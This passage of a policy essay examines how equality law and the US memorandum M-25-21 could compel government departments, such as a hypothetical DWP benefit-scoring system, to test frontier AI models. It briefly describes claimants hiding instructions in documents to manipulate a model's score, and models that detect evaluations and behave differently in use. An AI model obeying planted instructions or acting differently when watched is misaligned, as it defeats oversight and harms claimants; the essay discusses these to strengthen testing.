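Developers can also use the courts to weaken evaluation laws. In the United States, rules that make companies publish information are open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those requirements.

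A developer could use this ruling to challenge SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both rely on developers publishing information. It might argue that its view of what counts as an unacceptable catastrophic risk is an opinion the state cannot force it to express. The states would reply that test results are facts about a commercial product, and that governments have more freedom to make companies disclose such facts. This reply seems strong for test results but weaker for the reasoning that developers must publish about thresholds and safeguards.

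Developers do not always win. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law during the case. In Europe, the online retailer Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform under a different EU law and lost in September 2025, as PPC Land notes. AI developers can likewise ask the EU's courts to overturn the Commission's decisions under the AI Act.

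The federal government may also try to limit the state laws. IAPP describes a White House order that seeks to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal legislation. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

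States could reduce the risk of a First Amendment challenge by requiring developers to test their models and report the results confidentially to a regulator, because a duty to test a product regulates what a company does more than what it says. But the public would lose the published frameworks and summaries that make it possible to notice a broken promise, and would depend even more on the regulator to enforce the law.

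## Whether the facial recognition route reaches frontier models in government

A member of the public can do little when a developer skips an evaluation. But once a government department uses the developer's model, they can take the department to court with the same argument that worked against South Wales Police.

There is a strong case that this argument carries over. The equality duty covers all of a public authority's functions, so it applies to language models as well as cameras, and a department cannot leave compliance to a supplier or wait for someone to prove bias. Benefit claimants also have more at stake than Bridges did. The cameras scanned him for a moment, whereas a model that wrongly marks a claim as suspicious can leave a family waiting for money. A language model is also in some ways easier to test, because a department can run thousands of claims through it without recruiting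 people to walk past a camera.

Suppose Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) rents access to a frontier model to sort claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The model reads each application and the attached documents, then gives the claim a risk score. Officials check the claims with the highest scores before paying them, and the department pays the rest without checking them.

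The example is invented but plausible. DWP handled the claims of about 24 million people in the year to August 2024, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, so it has good reason to automate. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review in November 2026, with staff making all the decisions. DWP has been more cautious about using AI to spot urgent messages from claimants. According to its *Urgent Journal Messages*, it considered large language models for this but does not currently use them.

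### Which decision a claimant would challenge

Sorting benefit claims is clearly a public function. But after the Enfield ruling, a claimant would have to tie the demand for testing to a particular decision, such as choosing the model, setting the score that triggers a check, or continuing to use the model after the first results.

DWP might say that it was too early to assess anything when it signed the contract. In March 2026 an MP asked about Nexus, a broad AI contract that DWP had awarded to IBM. The minister, Andrew Western, replied that DWP had not carried out an equality impact assessment at that point because the contract did not itself put any service into use. He said that DWP assesses each project before it goes live (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

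That is reasonable, since nobody can assess a project that doesn't exist yet. But the contract may determine whether DWP can test the model later. If it lets the supplier change the model without notice, or bars DWP from publishing test results, DWP could become as dependent on its supplier as South Wales Police were on NEC.

### What the developer's tests leave out

A frontier developer publishes far more about its model than NEC did about its software. Much of this concerns dangerous capabilities and general ability at tasks such as mathematics and programming, but a high score in mathematics is no evidence that the model treats benefit claimants fairly.

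Some developers also publish results on bias. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one kind of question, the story mentions two people from different groups, and the model is asked which of them did something wrong. The right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model that keeps choosing the person from one group is relying on a stereotype. A good result is reassuring, but BBQ was designed around American stereotypes, and none of its questions resembles an application for Universal Credit.

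The developer can't fill this gap alone, because it doesn't know DWP's instructions to the model, the cut-off score or the mix of claims. These matter just as the threshold and watchlist do in facial recognition. A department that relied only on the published evaluations would therefore probably breach the duty, much as South Wales Police did when they produced the manufacturer's assurance.

A model could discriminate even if it never sees a claimant's age or race, though DWP might argue otherwise. Big Issue reports that the department sees a low risk of bias in a tool for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, because the model receives only medical conditions. But many conditions are much more common in one group than another. Sickle cell disease mostly affects Black people in Britain, and endometriosis almost exclusively affects women. Disability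 is itself a protected characteristic, so a tool that handles some conditions badly could disadvantage disabled people directly.

### What the department would have to measure

DWP already uses machine learning, though not a frontier model, to look for fraud in requests for advances, which tide new claimants over until their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection.

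DWP checks for unfairness by comparing how often the model marks each group's requests as high risk, and how often an official then confirms that those requests were fraudulent. If both figures are higher for one group than for the comparison group, DWP takes this as a sign that the model is working properly.

That method can miss a serious difference in how often the model wrongly flags honest people. If N is the number of requests from a group, h the share marked as high risk and c the share of those that officials confirm as fraudulent, then:

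wrongly flagged = N × h × (1 − c)

Some invented figures show the problem:

| | Comparison group | Second group | Second group compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Marked as high risk | 500 | 2,000 | 4 times as many |
| Confirmed as fraudulent | 30% | 45% | 1.5 times the share |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | 1,100 | 3.1 times as many |

DWP would regard this result as good because both of its measures are higher for the second group. Yet the model wrongly flags about three times as many honest people in that group. If fraud is more common among that group's requests, no scoring system can make every measure equal at once, and DWP might decide that the difference is acceptable. The equality duty would allow this, but only if DWP had first seen the last row of the table.

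DWP has designed part of its system well. Officials review a random sample of requests alongside those the model flags, without knowing which are which, so a flag can't influence their decisions. The random sample also shows how much fraud the model misses. The Home Office had no such published check on its visa-streaming program.

The biggest gap is in the data about claimants. DWP measured only one protected characteristic, age, because fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. People aged 45 and over were more likely to be flagged than those aged 35 to 44, but officials were less likely to find those flags correct. Foreign nationals were also flagged more often, but their rate of confirmed fraud was no higher. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime, pointing out that an official makes every decision and that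 the typical delay for an honest claimant is one day.

That decision is probably lawful on age, because DWP knew about the difference and weighed it. DWP had no information to weigh on race or sex. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating this as an excuse, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* After Bridges, however, a gap in the records is a reason to make further enquiries.

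If DWP were using a language model, it could make some of these enquiries without knowing anyone's ethnicity. It could take real claims, remove the personal details, and make several copies that differ only in the claimant's name or sex. Testers would need to run each copy several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model consistently scores the copies differently, the name or sex must be affecting the scores.

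This would not catch indirect effects. The model might, for example, distrust clumsy English or frequent changes of address, which are more common in some groups. To measure those, DWP would need thoroughly checked claims from people willing to state their ethnicity. Suppose it wanted to detect a false alarm rate of 4% in one group against 2% in another. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding the difference, the number of honest claims it would need from each group is roughly:

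7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

Testing across five ethnic groups would require about 5,700 claims. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister says that DWP is paying for up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff. If each of them checked two claims, that would be enough. The department would find it hard to argue that this was more than a reasonable step.

### How DWP has tested its language models

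The language models that DWP already uses have had much less testing than this. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that reads about 25,000 letters a day and picks out people who may need urgent help, for instance because they mention suicide. The software runs on BART, an older model with about 406 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

Before using the software, the developers tried it on at least 15 made-up documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It made no mistakes, but 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%. Staff then checked the results every day in a controlled live trial and adjusted the settings, which was probably more informative. The software does not decide anyone's benefits, and the older ways of finding vulnerable people are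 still in place, so a modest test may have been proportionate. The same test would not be enough for a model that decides whose payments to delay.

Another DWP tool matches the illnesses that claimants describe to standard medical terms. An earlier version matched chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure. The department says that a newer language model is 87% accurate, but Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* objects that the department tested only 360 cases. That is enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about four percentage points, but too few to compare people with different conditions, which would be the most important comparison under the equality duty.

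So far, claimants have learned about these tests without winning a case. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page analysis of the advances model. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish such analyses, according to the Public Law Project.

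Other enquiries produced less. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with "no further action", according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). In October an MP asked how often AI had referred claims from each protected group for investigation. The minister gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to an official who decides whether to pay, which presumably does not count as a direct referral.

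### The American rule, M-25-21

The US government has written down much of what a British court would have to infer. On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). It sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if they rely on its output this way to decide who gets benefits, detect benefit fraud or identify people by their faces.

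Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must still test the system, either by querying the service and observing its answers or by sending test data to the supplier and obtaining the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its effects on civil rights and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

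On paper, these rules are stricter than the British duty in most respects:

| | Equality duty after Bridges | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Reasonable steps to find out the effect on different groups | A test of expected real-world results |
| Trials | Covered | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| A bad result | The body may carry on after rigorous consideration | The agency must stop if it cannot properly reduce the risk |
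| Who enforces it | Anyone with a sufficient interest can go to court | The White House budget office |

The exemption for trials could be important because an American agency might call its use of a language model a trial for years, as South Wales Police did with facial recognition. An agency using the exemption must let people opt out, but only "when possible".

A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, renew the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver.

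Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. Reporters contacted 28 of them for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance entries for 90 systems and withdrawn or postponed four others. NASA said that its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own records showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no update. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces.

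The reporters found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not classify as high-impact. Agencies can avoid testing more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Department of Energy made that decision for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency made it for a records system. These decisions may have been correct, but they removed the duty to test.

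The high-impact category was still in use in August 2026. That month the government's personnel agency told other agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Vought's list includes pre-employment screening, so the agency must think that AI that only supports a recruiter is not a principal basis for the decision. DWP could say the same about our imagined model, because an official would check every claim with a high score. The argument is weak for claims that the model delays, because the score alone causes the delay.

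The rules would be difficult to enforce in court. A footnote states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". That disclaimer does not forbid lawsuits, and the same footnote covers what should happen if a court blocks part of the memorandum. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. An internal instruction with such a disclaimer probably does not create that kind of legal requirement. Congress has separately required agencies to list their uses of AI, so a court could more easily order an agency to publish a missing list than to run a test the memorandum requires.

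A harmed claimant might still use the memorandum as evidence. If an agency cut someone's benefits using a model it had never tested, and gave no reason for ignoring the government's own rules, a judge could find the decision arbitrary. This would help only with federal benefits, because the memorandum does not apply to the states, which run much of the American welfare system.

### Risks outside equality law

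The most serious objection to using the Bridges argument for frontier models is that the equality duty concerns discrimination, not weapons, hacking or loss of human control. A model that gave people of all groups the same help with building a biological weapon would satisfy the duty.

Other duties cover some of the gap. Article 32 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, where appropriate to the risk. This would matter to a department whose model reads documents from the public, because a claimant could hide an instruction in a document telling the model to give the claim a low score or reveal another person's details. DWP would have to test whether this works, and a court could find that it had not, without having to decide how much risk was acceptable.

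Public bodies also have a general duty to make reasonable enquiries before deciding. The duty comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about schools, and in principle covers any relevant risk, including a dangerous capability. But a court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information, and a department that had read the developer's safety report would easily meet that standard. It would also be odd to expect a welfare department to investigate a model's biological weapons risk, since refusing to use the model to sort benefit claims would not stop anyone else from using it.

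The developer is not usually a public authority. Section 149 also applies to private bodies when they exercise public functions, but supplying software to an official who makes the decision is unlikely to count as a public function. A court can therefore put pressure on the developer only through its customer. A large department might persuade a supplier to help with testing, but it has much less influence over how a global company trains its next model, because the company can afford to lose the contract.

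### Models without a single use

Facial recognition software does one thing, but a frontier model can write letters, summarise medical reports and produce computer code, so nobody can test all its possible uses.

This is not much of a problem in the benefits example, because the department has chosen a use and can test that use. American agencies also assess each use rather than the whole model. It is harder when a department gives all its staff a general assistant. One official may use it to correct spelling, and another may ask it whether a claimant is telling the truth. The department might never have decided that the assistant should judge honesty, so a claimant would struggle to identify the decision that required an assessment. The Copilot assistants that the Department of Energy reclassified show how easily such software can fall outside a rule about specific uses.

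A department could reduce the risk by forbidding certain uses and checking a sample of what staff ask the assistant. A claimant could then challenge the department if it failed to enforce the ban. But without a record of how staff use the assistant, neither the department nor the court would know whether the assistant had affected a decision.

### Models that suspect a test

Facial recognition software cannot detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, but a frontier model might. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently in use. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, found that they are becoming harder to oversee in several ways (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

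A court that accepts a clean test result could therefore be wrong about the model even if the testers did everything properly. The judges in Thompson struggled with a much simpler point about watchlists, so they would need an expert to explain this one.

DWP can test the benefits model by running it on real claims as they arrive, while officials continue to decide every claim in the old way. Nothing in the model's input would reveal that it was being tested, because the test differs from normal use only in that nobody acts on the scores. DWP could repeat the test without warning after the model goes live.

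Tests for dangerous behaviour are harder to disguise, since they often depend on situations that rarely occur in ordinary work. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A later model may be better at spotting the difference. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, so they can look for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. A benefits claimant has no way to demand that access, and a welfare department may not have it either.

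### Secret evidence

National security would rarely affect a case about benefits. DWP is more likely to withhold information because releasing it would help fraudsters or reveal a supplier's trade secrets, and a judge can address either concern by restricting who sees the documents.

The obstacle is much greater for the police, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies. In Britain, the High Court can hear sensitive evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant's interests but generally cannot discuss the evidence with the claimant. This allows a judge to see a secret evaluation, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the system exists.

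### The model may be gone before the judgment

Bridges waited almost 32 months from the first scan to the Court of Appeal's judgment. Thompson's case took about 26 months from the stop at London Bridge to a first ruling. During those 26 months, OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and several models in between. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after releasing it.

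If a department changed models every six months, a case that took as long as Thompson's would end about four models later, and one that took as long as Bridges's about five. The claimant's evidence would then concern software the department no longer used, and the department could argue, perhaps correctly, that the new model was better.

A claimant can partly avoid this problem by challenging the department's practice of adopting models without testing them, because a judgment about the practice would still matter after the first model is no longer in use. The equality duty continues after a system is in use, and a new model can behave differently enough that the department should assess it again. M-25-21 similarly requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant changes.

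Testing also gets faster once a department has done it properly. If DWP kept a set of several thousand claims with known correct outcomes, it could test a new model on them within days. It would have to add new claims from time to time and keep the set from the developer so that it did not end up in the training data. A court would achieve more by ordering a department to build such a set than by ordering a test of the current model.

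### Proposals for reform

Some proposals would make it easier for people to sue. In the United States, Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would require independent evaluations before AI makes or assists important decisions, and would let individuals go to court. A similar British law could allow claims in the ordinary civil courts and give people longer than three months to bring them. But claimants would still have to find out that a model was involved, so they would also need a right to be told. DWP's officials do not know whether the advances model selected the request in front of them, so they could not tell the claimant.

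Andrew Selbst, an American legal scholar, suggested in a 2017 article on police prediction software that forces should publish impact statements modelled on those in environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead, and a court can stop the project until the agency has done so. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a related rule for Britain in a 2024 bill that would require public authorities to complete an impact assessment before using an algorithmic system.

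The orders in Kenya and Buenos Aires suggest that stopping a system until the work is finished would be more effective than a declaration. Environmental law also shows the limits of this approach. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the navy's sonar training even though the navy had not prepared a full impact statement. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer heavily to agencies about what a statement should contain. Agencies have also learned to write very long statements to protect themselves from lawsuits. An AI rule would work better if it required a few specified measurements, such as the false alarm rate for each group, and little prose. It would also need an exception for urgent cases, since switching off a model that speeds up payments could hurt the people the rule is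 meant to protect.

A specialist body could deal with the technical disputes that ordinary judges avoid. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in a 2019 lecture that an expert commission should examine algorithms before public bodies use them. A tribunal could bring similar expertise to disputes, as Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal does by including economists on its panels. A panel with a statistician might have resolved the argument between Utley and Chiswick about how much of London counted as a hotspot. A tribunal would be quicker only if it had enough staff and strict deadlines, and it would still depend on someone bringing a case.

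The most modest proposal is to put testing into government contracts. Vought's memorandum encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy and to consider contract terms on monitoring its performance. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, introduced AI-specific contract terms on 19 October 2026, after making some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A good contract could give a department advance notice of a new model, permission to test it and the right to keep the old one until the tests are finished.

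Normally only the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could enforce contract terms that let it test each new model, so a contract is no substitute for a claimant's right to go to court. But those terms would remove DWP's best excuse for not testing, because it could hardly argue that it had taken every reasonable step if it had the right to test and never used it.
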